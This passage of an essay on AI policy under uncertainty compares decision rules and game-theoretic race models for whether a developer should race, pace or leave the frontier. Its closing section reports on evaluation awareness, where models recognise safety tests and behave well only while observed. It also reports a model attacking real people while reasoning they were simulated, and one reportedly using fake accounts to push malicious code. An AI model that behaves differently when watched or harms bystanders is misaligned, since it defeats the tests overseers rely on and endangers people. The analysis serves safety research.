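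For example, at *s* = 25, pacing would be 20 points better than leaving in the middling world, and leaving would be 17 points better than pacing in the hard one. If the developer could divide its effort, it should put 46 percent into leaving and 54 percent into pacing, which would make its largest regret 9.2 points instead of 17.

But it is unclear what leaving the frontier by 46 percent would mean. The formula assumes that treating half as many people does half the good and half the harm. This is reasonable for most medicines, because a drug's side effects harm only those who take it. The assumption fails for systems that could escape human control, because one such system may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that, in the hard world, each company that trains a superhuman system has an independent 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If ten companies do so, the total risk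 is 99.9 percent. If a government stops five of them, it gives up part of the technology's benefit but lowers the risk only to 96.9 percent.

A planner can also divide a choice by tossing a coin, but the world still faces the full consequences of whichever option comes up. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment often forbid giving different people different treatments, and that a planner may also have to avoid random choices. A planner who can do neither should pick the option that would have received more than half, which is pacing in this case.

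Other AI decisions are easier to divide. A developer can spread its research money over several approaches to alignment, or a government can let a few hospitals use a system before the rest. These hedges make sense as long as a failure stays local. Training a model that might endanger everyone doesn't meet that condition, so the argument for diversification doesn't support even limited training of such a model.

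### Testing policies across many futures

All the rules so far choose from a fixed list of policies. *Robust decision-making* is a procedure for improving that list. It tests policies across many possible futures and seeks one that does acceptably in most of them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed it at the RAND Corporation for what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. People disagree about all three in AI policy.

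The analysts start by sorting the problem into four parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Actions that the decision-maker can take | Full speed, pacing or leaving |
| Uncertainties | Factors outside its control | How hard alignment is, and what rivals do |
| Relationships | How actions and outside factors produce outcomes | The payoffs |
| Measures | Standards for judging the outcomes | A minimum expected value, for instance |

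A computer then calculates how each policy performs in hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions. Analysts use the model to find out which assumptions each policy depends on, so they don't have to claim that it predicts the future. They look for a simple description of the futures in which a promising policy fails, such as "rivals overtake and alignment is hard". Then they redesign the policy to do better in those futures and test it again.

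The redesigned policy usually adapts to events. It combines actions to take now with *signposts*, which are developments to watch for, and a planned response to each. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal to bring these methods to AI governance, compares this to preparing for the board game Othello. A player can test a general strategy, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, in billions of simulated games, find that it does badly in the endgame, and prepare a different response for that stage. This is better than planning a whole game around the opponent's most likely moves, because that plan is useless once the opponent does something else.

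Lempert and colleagues applied the method to global sustainable development over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the opposing sides of the debate. They tested fixed strategies ranging from "Stay the Course" to a "Crash Effort" and concluded that no fixed strategy was robust. They then considered strategies that set milestones, followed by one with a "Safety Valve".

### Setting a floor

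In the running example, suppose the developer requires an expected value of at least 35 under every member of its credal set. At *s* = 10, the lowest expected values are 36.2 for pacing, 33 for full speed and 32 for leaving, so only pacing passes. Leaving would also pass if *s* were 15 or more.

Pacing passes by little more than a point, so the next step is to look for futures in which it fails. Its payoff of 65 in the middling world assumed that no less careful rival overtook the developer. Its expected value changes as follows if that payoff is lower:

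| Pacing's payoff in the middling world | Hard world 10% likely | 35% likely | 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 (no rival overtakes) | 71.5 | 53.8 | 36.2 |
| 55 | 67.0 | 50.6 | 34.2 |
| 45 | 62.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 |

Pacing fails in two of the nine cases, both with a high chance of the hard world and trouble from rivals. At a 60 percent chance of the hard world, it fails if its middling payoff drops below 59. A developer that relies on pacing therefore needs to watch its lead over less careful rivals and should decide in advance what to do if it loses that lead.

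If the developer raises the floor to 40, none of the three options passes. Leaving falls below 40 once the probability of the hard world exceeds 45 percent, full speed once it exceeds 50 percent, and pacing once it exceeds 55 percent. No rule for choosing among these options can fix this, so the developer needs a new option.

To pass at a floor of 40, pacing would need a payoff of 84 instead of 65 in the middling world, or 14.3 instead of 8 in the hard one. An option that adds about six points in the hard world may be easier to find than one that adds 19 in the middling world. In an earlier variation, a commitment to stop if tests point to the hard world was assumed to raise pacing's payoff there to 20. Pacing's lowest expected value would then be 43.4, and it would still pass if false alarms lowered its payoff by up to 8.5 points in each of the other two worlds. Limits that also bind rivals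 could raise pacing's payoff in the hard world too.

The floor needs a justification. If catastrophe and the best outcome were the only possibilities, an expected value of 35 would mean a 65 percent chance of catastrophe. Few people would call that acceptable, even as the most pessimistic estimate in a range. A developer that sets the floor after seeing the scores can always place it just below the score of its favourite option. It would be better to decide first how much risk people should have to bear, and to conclude that the options are inadequate if none of them meets the floor.

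### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory* also starts with a required level of performance, but it measures how wrong a best guess can be before an option falls short. Suppose the developer requires an expected value of 40, and its best guess is that the hard world is 35 percent likely. Pacing can tolerate an error of about 20 percentage points in that guess, compared with 15 for full speed and 10 for leaving, so info-gap theory recommends pacing. Unlike a fixed floor across the credal set, it can rank the options even when none of them meets the requirement throughout the set.

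The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that this method searches outwards from a single estimate. If the estimate is very poor, the truth may be far from it, and an option that withstands small errors may still fail. The estimate can also decide the result when options fail in opposite directions. Suppose that leaving risks an authoritarian victory and scores 20 in the easy world, but that *s* is 60. Leaving now meets the requirement of 40 only if the hard world is at least 27 percent likely, and pacing meets it only up to 55 percent. Under this method, a developer whose best guess is 35 percent should pace, because pacing has a margin of 20 percentage points and leaving has only 8. A developer whose best guess is 50 percent should leave. The objection is strong for AI policy, where people turn to such methods because they don't trust anyone's best guess.

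### What a climate study did with 100 models

Climate economists face a similar problem, with rival models and no agreed probabilities, and they have taken regret much further. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the world by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. They found the best path of emission cuts for each model, tested each of these 100 policies in all 100 models, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

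The winning policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Under this policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and reaches 2.6°C in the worst one. Across all the policies and models, peak warming averages 2.6°C and can reach 5°C. Rennels and colleagues also calculated that the best policy for someone who treats all 100 models as equally likely reaches zero net emissions nearly 30 years later.

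The regret-based policy is so strict because emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little. The largest regret from emitting too much is about 15 times the largest from emitting too little. The highest regrets come mainly from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth.

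This illustrates a general weakness of minimax rules. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner has to set a single quantity, such as the capacity of a power system, at most two scenarios determine the answer in well-behaved problems, however many are considered. The planner then has to justify including those two scenarios instead of justifying probabilities. A regulator choosing how far to slow AI development would be in the same position, and debate would soon turn to whether the most alarming and most reassuring models should be included.

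Part of the 30-year gap may also come from restricting the choice to 100 candidate policies, rather than from an aversion to regret. Rennels and colleagues tried minimising average regret instead of maximum regret, and the policy they found also eliminates emissions by 2050. They take this as a sign that the result does not depend much on the form of regret. But minimising average regret with equal weights is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare with equal weights, which is what the slower policy does. The difference is that the policy with the lowest average regret had to be one of the 100 candidates, while the slower policy could take any feasible path.

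### Few applications to AI

To repeat the climate study for AI, researchers would need several models of how fast capabilities grow, how hard alignment is, how rivals respond, and how good or bad the results would be. Jones and Bostrom have already modelled the value of AI and the loss from extinction, and Gan has modelled the timing of safety research. But they use different measures of value, and none of their models includes rivals that respond to a developer's choices. Researchers would have to make all the models use the same measure of value and accept the same policies as inputs, such as a maximum rate of progress or a date for a halt. They would also need a range for how much a month of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

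Climate researchers can check their models against past temperatures, but nobody can do this for models of AI takeover, so there would be less reason to exclude the extreme models that drive the result. The policies in the study by Rennels and colleagues also never change as people learn more. This omission matters more for AI, because much of the case for pacing is that it gives people time to learn.

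Several authors recommend robust decision-making for AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments use it to choose which emergency capabilities to build, favouring those that are useful in many futures or protect cheaply against the worst ones. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that leading developers already have half of an adaptive policy, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards. But these triggers are internal to each company and cover one kind of hazard at a time. For instance, they don't provide for a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would file their planned responses to a shared set of scenarios.

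Neither work tests AI policies across a large set of simulated futures, and very few applications of that kind seem to exist. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* reports no known examples in AI governance, though free software for it exists. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience as areas where RAND uses the method, but does not list AI.

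RAND's best-known work on preparing for advanced AI uses discussion exercises instead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants in discussing an imagined crisis on the way to human-level AI. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 sessions over a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. These exercises can show how officials might react under pressure and which plans they lack. But nine scenarios are too few to map where a policy fails, and people in a two-hour game can't test the same policy under a thousand sets of assumptions. They would be a good source of assumptions for a computer model, particularly about how governments behave.

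An adaptive policy, even one based on a good model, works only if its signposts appear early enough to act on. According to the source of the Othello comparison, they may not when everyone involved has reasons to keep information secret. For example, a developer that plans to change course when a rival catches up may learn that this has happened only when the rival announces its new AI model.

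## How rivals respond when one developer slows down

The payoff from leaving the frontier in the hard world had a starting value of *s* = 10, equivalent to a 7 percent chance that leaving would lead everyone else to stop. Nobody has measured that chance, but economists and philosophers have modelled races between developers to work out what a rival would gain or lose by speeding up, slowing down or carrying on.

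### An early model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the chance that its AI works safely. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

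Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. The teams settle where none of them would gain by changing its own level of care, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. The chance of disaster there is

1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2, everyone is completely careful. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. It falls to 50 percent if one of the five leaves, and to 20 percent if all five stay but their enmity halves.

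A team's departure helps in this model because the remaining teams face less competition. But each team chooses only once, so no team can later react to what another does.

### Three laboratories and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race over time among three laboratories. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, which builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-third chance if all three finish together.

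Gan then asks how much a further month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. When *N* laboratories race, the answer is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), *κ* measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each laboratory bears only 1/*N* of the danger its own speed adds. With three laboratories, the total is 8.3 percent a month. A rule that slowed every laboratory equally would leave the odds of winning unchanged and take all the danger into account, so another month would be worthwhile even if it reduced the hazard by only 0.25 percent.

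| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for racing are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and chose *κ* so that the laboratories would race at 50 percent. The table is therefore useful mainly for comparing racing with the other rows. A common rule without a time limit removes most of the danger, but it cuts capability research almost to nothing. If politicians will tolerate only a year's delay, the risk is still 47 percent.

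Gan also tries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, and a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay if the delay reduces the hazard by 1.7 percent. The prize for speed also explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule. The other cause of the gap is that each laboratory neglects the danger it imposes on the rest, and the prize's share depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 44 percent of the gap, compared with 65 percent at the higher risk. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, laboratories would race at least this hard even without a prize for speed.

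The risk from racing rises with the number of competitors, from 53 percent with two laboratories to 81 percent with four or five, provided the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. A developer's presence in the race is therefore weak evidence that it expects the race to go well.

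### When only one laboratory slows down

Gan next holds one laboratory at a lower speed and lets the other two respond:

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all slow equally | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals also slow down a little, because each has one fewer serious competitor for the prize. But when the developer slows down only very slightly, rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to the rest of a laboratory's business and speed up if it is small. The prize size that Gan assumes is exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

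Most of the fall in risk from 75 to 57 percent would happen even if the rivals didn't react. Gan assumes that each laboratory produces a third of the hazard when all three go at the same speed. If one nearly stops and the others continue at 50 percent, the risk drops to 61 percent, and the rivals' slowdown removes only another four points. With a baseline risk of 25 percent, the same calculation gives about 18.5 percent if the rivals don't react.

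The result depends heavily on whether danger adds up across laboratories. It does if each laboratory's systems might escape control independently. But if the danger comes mainly from the world's most advanced system, one laboratory's departure removes almost none of it as long as another laboratory is equally advanced.

### When rivals will slow down too

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that only the most advanced system matters. At every moment, two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. While the leader is above it, there is a risk of catastrophe, which can grow with the leader's distance from the threshold.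 A catastrophe ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a rate *β* with its rival's. Suppose both firms are at the threshold. If they race together instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that keeps to the safe pace while its rival races gives up more than that, (1 − *g*)*α*. These two quantities divide the possible hazards into three ranges:

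- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

For a hazard that varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh substitute the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.

As an example, let *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, with a constant hazard of 0.8 above the threshold (the units are arbitrary):

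| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Pacing becomes possible at a hazard of | Racing stops being an equilibrium above | Result at a hazard of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

When two firms could end up either racing or both going slowly, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh describe a firm with a small lead that considers slowing down. If its rival is willing to pace itself too, the rival catches up and both then advance safely. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races too.

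Pacing is harder to sustain when safety progress is slow, as it would be in the pessimistic scenario. The threshold always rises in the model, so alignment is never unsolvable, but a *g* close to zero resembles a world where it is too hard to solve in time. A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain. But if both firms are already far above the threshold, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about everyone else's losses.

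The model also implies that leaving can be a worse way to restrain a rival than pacing. At *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.8, two firms can pace together because each expects that if it races, the other will too. If one firm instead freezes its capability for good, it can no longer threaten to race in response. With a discount rate of 3, the other firm earns 0.56 per unit of initial profit by racing and 0.50 by keeping to the safe pace, so it races. The danger is then as great as if both had raced, because the danger depends only on the leader.

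### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

A developer can respond to a rival's acceleration only if it notices. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to firms that develop new systems internally and reveal them after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can then race unobserved for the whole delay and keep the resulting lead after its rival finds out. In the middle range of hazards, provided the hazard never rises above that range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Pacing fails with any delay if the hazard is lower, but can survive any delay if it is higher. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as those from the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased systems.

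The older model leads to the opposite recommendation. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows anyone's capability, 33 percent when each team knows its own, and 42 percent when everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead.

The models disagree because they let players do different things with information about their rivals. Armstrong and colleagues' teams act only once, so knowing that a rival is close just makes them more reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later if a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters the rival from doing so. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to the situation of frontier developers, who compete over many models and several years. But deterrence works only if a developer sees a rival's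 progress while it can still catch up.

Gan considers an extreme form of openness in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they release.

### Two states and a moratorium

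Nobody can bind both the United States and China in the way a government can bind its own companies. Many people conclude that the two are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, however, argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest.

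In this model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions, while a state that races accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If the winner takes everything, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0. A racing state is more likely to win than a pausing one, and its advantage is greater if both sides know roughly what it takes to build superintelligence.

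For two equally capable states with little uncertainty about the technology, the published formulas give two thresholds for *C*. When *C* is above about 1.6, each state will pause if the other does. When it is above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Between these values, each state wants to do whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call a trust problem.

These numbers are easier to judge on the scale of the running example, with catastrophe at 0 and a safe win at 100. The thresholds then concern how highly a state scores a safe victory by its rival. They vary a good deal with the assumed 15 percent:

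| Chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins | Pauses if its rival pauses, when it scores the rival's safe victory above | Pauses even if its rival races, when that score is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 84 |
| 15% | 61 | 90 |
| 40% | 19 | 98 |

In the model, a more dangerous race makes mutual restraint easier but unilateral restraint harder. The second effect depends on the assumption that precautions slow a state down, so that a state taking larger risks gains a larger advantage over a rival that pauses.

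The 15 percent figure is a judgment, although Roussel and colleagues call it evidence-based. They cite the survey by Grace and colleagues and an older one that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent, but neither survey asked how likely catastrophe would be if one state won a race. The model also assumes that superintelligence is perfectly safe if the winner takes maximum precautions, which excludes the case where alignment is very hard.

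Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives another numerical example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the competitor rushes, your country has a strong reason to rush too. But if the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a better position if humanity survives may not be worth that. Carlsmith compares this to a *stag hunt*, in which hunters catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each will chase a hare instead if the others seem likely to.

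Suppose a state scores its own victory at 100, its rival's at 20, as in the earlier example of an authoritarian victory, and a shared future at 60. In Carlsmith's example, mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 60, or 54, and rushing while the other side holds back is worth 50, so the state should hold back. With Roussel and colleagues' 15 percent, the same state would race whatever its rival did. At 40 percent, it would pause if its rival paused. People who agree on how bad losing would be can therefore disagree about whether a moratorium is possible if they disagree about how much danger racing adds.

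Carlsmith warns that real governments may not fit either game. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush regardless and would not want an agreement under which everyone slowed down. The evidence on what governments believe is mixed. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, expert statements and new safety institutes as signs that concern is growing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right about China, American restraint would be less likely to give China the lead immediately, and an American sprint could prompt China to start racing.

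### Burning a lead and dropping out

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one developer can choose alone from restraint that several developers adopt together. A developer acting alone can *burn a lead*, using the time it is ahead of its rivals to work on safety without falling behind, or it can *drop out of the race* and accept falling behind. In the running example, pacing resembles burning a lead and leaving resembles dropping out.

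A developer that uses its lead to slow down has only until its rivals catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with half the computing power of a paused leader could catch up in about eight months, one with a tenth in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half years. A pause might slow these efficiency gains by reducing experiments, while AI that automates research could speed them up.

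Dropping out has no such time limit, but the remaining developers still pose the danger. Carlsmith lists several reasons to drop out anyway. The developer may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, hope to slightly reduce the pressure on others, or want to act as it thinks everyone in its position should. It can also continue safety research and give the results away.

Collective restraint avoids these limits if it covers enough developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 sets no limit on the speed of development, so it is not an example of such restraint. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both national regulation and international agreements, but less so about national regulation, partly because a neutral national agency can examine each company's case for safety without passing its secrets to competitors. A government willing to make an agreement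 with a hostile state might still not trust an international inspector with its most valuable algorithms. A treaty could avoid this problem by banning all further development, but it would then have no procedure for approving a system that turned out to be safe.

International restraint could also do harm by concentrating control over AI in one project or one dominant country, or by letting authoritarian states catch up. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that a large coalition of countries could limit computing power well enough to gain at least a few years, but that hidden work on algorithms makes a pause of decades much harder to enforce. He wants governments to prepare the means to slow down before they know whether they will need them.

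### What the models imply for *s*

Very few of the numbers in these models come from measurement. The 75 percent risk is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan assumed the size of the prize and the equal division of danger among laboratories. Carlsmith's figures of 50, 60 and 10 percent are illustrative. The eight-month halving time is a statistical estimate, but its 95 percent range is 5 to 14 months. The models are therefore more useful for showing which assumptions change *s* than for estimating its value.

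Suppose survival is worth 100, so that the payoff of 5 for full speed in the hard world means a 5 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The cumulative hazard is then about 3.0. If the developer is one of three that contribute equally to this hazard, its departure cuts the hazard to about 2.0 and raises the chance of survival to 14 percent.

| Assumption about the danger and the rivals | *s* |
|---|---|
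| Only the most advanced system is dangerous, and a level rival carries on | 5 |
| Ten developers contribute equally, and the other nine carry on | 7 |
| Three developers contribute equally, and the other two carry on | 14 |
| Three developers contribute equally, and the other two slow down as in Gan's model | 16 |

If the other entries stay the same, a maximin developer would leave when *s* is 14 or 16, since its threshold is 8. The thresholds for maxmin expected utility, minimax regret and the baseline are 17, 28 and 33, so a developer following any of those would pace. If leaving is worth 80 when everyone stops and 14 when nobody does, it must have about a 29 percent chance of stopping the race altogether for *s* to exceed 33. Under maxmin expected utility, 5 percent would be enough.

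Pacing could also persuade rivals to hold back. Each point this added to pacing's payoff of 8 in the hard world would raise the baseline threshold for *s* by one point. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer can restrain a rival by pacing conditionally but not by leaving. A developer that leaves hoping to set an example needs some reason to think rivals will follow it rather than take its customers.

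Gan's results also cast doubt on the payoff of 45 that the running example gives leaving in the middling world. That payoff is ten points below full speed's because rivals carry on without the developer's safety research. In Gan's model, each laboratory learns only from its own safety research, so the others lose nothing when one leaves. If hazard in the middling world falls by the same proportions as before, leaving's payoff there rises to about 69 and pacing's becomes 61 to 64, close to the original 65. Leaving then comes out best in the baseline comparison, with an expected value of 55.7 against at most 54.2 for pacing, even though *s* is only 16.

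To justify staying, a developer therefore has to show that rivals use its safety research and that it could not produce the same research after leaving. Anthropic's claim that some safety methods work only on large models supports the second point only for research that needs the newest models.

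## Using test results to decide when to stop

A developer that cannot yet tell whether it should stay at the frontier could put off the decision by continuing to build systems, testing each one, and stopping if the evidence turned bad. An earlier variation on the running example assumed that this commitment would raise pacing's payoff in the hard world from 8 to 20. Whether that is realistic depends on how well the tests distinguish hard worlds from easier ones, how soon a warning arrives, and whether the developer stops as promised.

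### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices, such as destroying a wilderness. Suppose that felling a forest is worth 10, while preserving it has a 30 percent chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing. A planner who must make a final decision today should fell the forest, because preserving it has an expected value of only 9. But a planner who can wait a year to learn what preserving it is worth will preserve it if the value is 30 and fell it otherwise. Waiting has an expected value of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10, or 16, minus any loss from the delay. The extra 6, compared with felling today, is the *option value* of waiting.

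This argument requires no special aversion to risk. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

A catastrophe from AI would be irreversible, which favours waiting. For a single company, leaving the frontier may be almost irreversible too, because its staff and customers go elsewhere and its rivals pull ahead. Pacing seems to keep both choices open, but a developer could lose the option to stop without noticing, because it does not know which training run will produce a system it can't control. The forest planner knows which step is final and learns the answer for certain, whereas a developer has only its tests.

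### How far a pass moves the range

Suppose a model passes a safety test with probability 0.95 if alignment is easy or middling, and with probability 0.90 if it is hard. If the chance of the hard world was *p* before the test, Bayes' theorem makes it

0.90*p* / [0.90*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*)]

after a pass. The credal set of 10 to 60 percent becomes 9.5 to 58.7 percent, so the developer has learned almost nothing. If models in the hard world pass with probability 0.30 instead, the range becomes 3.4 to 32.1 percent. Call these the weak test and the strong test.

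| Result | Chance that alignment is hard | Only pacing is permissible if *s* is below | Only leaving is permissible if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10–60% | 17.0 | No possible value |
| Weak test, pass | 9.5–58.7% | 17.5 | No possible value |
| Weak test, fail | 18.2–75.0% | 12.5 | 68.8 |
| Strong test, pass | 3.4–32.1% | 36.5 | No possible value |
| Strong test, fail | 60.9–95.5% | 8.6 | 16.7 |

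A failure on the weak test is more informative than a pass, because it doubles the odds of the hard world. But 90 percent of models pass even in that world, so the developer will seldom see a failure.

A test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. With a 35 percent chance of the hard world, the developer starts out pacing. The next table shows how much expected value it gains by planning to stop after a failure, assuming that stopping then works as well as stopping now:

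| What happens after a failure | Gain from the weak test | Gain from the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer leaves alone, *s* = 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The developer leaves alone, *s* = 25 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Everyone halts, for a payoff of 45 in every world | 0.2 | 8.0 |

At *s* = 10, a failure on the weak test raises the chance of the hard world only to 52 percent. Leaving is the better choice only once that chance reaches 87 percent, so the developer should ignore the result. Even the strong test is nearly worthless at *s* = 10, because a developer that stops alone achieves little. Better tests and better coordination are worth much more together than separately.

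Pacing's payoff of 20 in the hard world requires stopping to be worth about 25 there if the test is the strong one. With the weak test, stopping would have to be worth 128, which is impossible because the scale ends at 100.

### Whether models recognise the tests

We cannot measure how often models pass tests in the hard world unless we know whether we live in it. The best indirect evidence concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. A misaligned model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over.

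The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Evaluation awareness is not new, and when Apollo Research tested the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it could not rule out that such awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates (Fortune, 2025).

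Suppose that aligned models pass the strong test 95 percent of the time, and that hard-world models pass at the same rate when they recognise the test but only 30 percent of the time when they don't. If hard-world models recognise a share *a* of the tests, they pass with probability 0.30 + 0.65*a*.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance of passing in the hard world | Range after a pass |
|---|---|---|
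| 0% | 0.30 | 3.4–32.1% |
| 43% | 0.58 | 6.3–47.8% |
| 96% | 0.92 | 9.8–59.3% |

At 96 percent, the strong test is slightly worse than the weak one. But this row is too pessimistic if evaluation awareness can leave a model's behavior unchanged. The 43 percent comes from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which researchers used tools that read the model's internal states. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that this is the share of transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because that effect determines which row of the table applies.

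The same gap makes improvements hard to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. If a developer can't tell which explanation is right, a clean result widens the range of probabilities, as described earlier.

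Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the situation is simulated. This seems right, because an evaluator who excuses such failures in effect raises the pass rate in the hard world, which makes a strong test weak.

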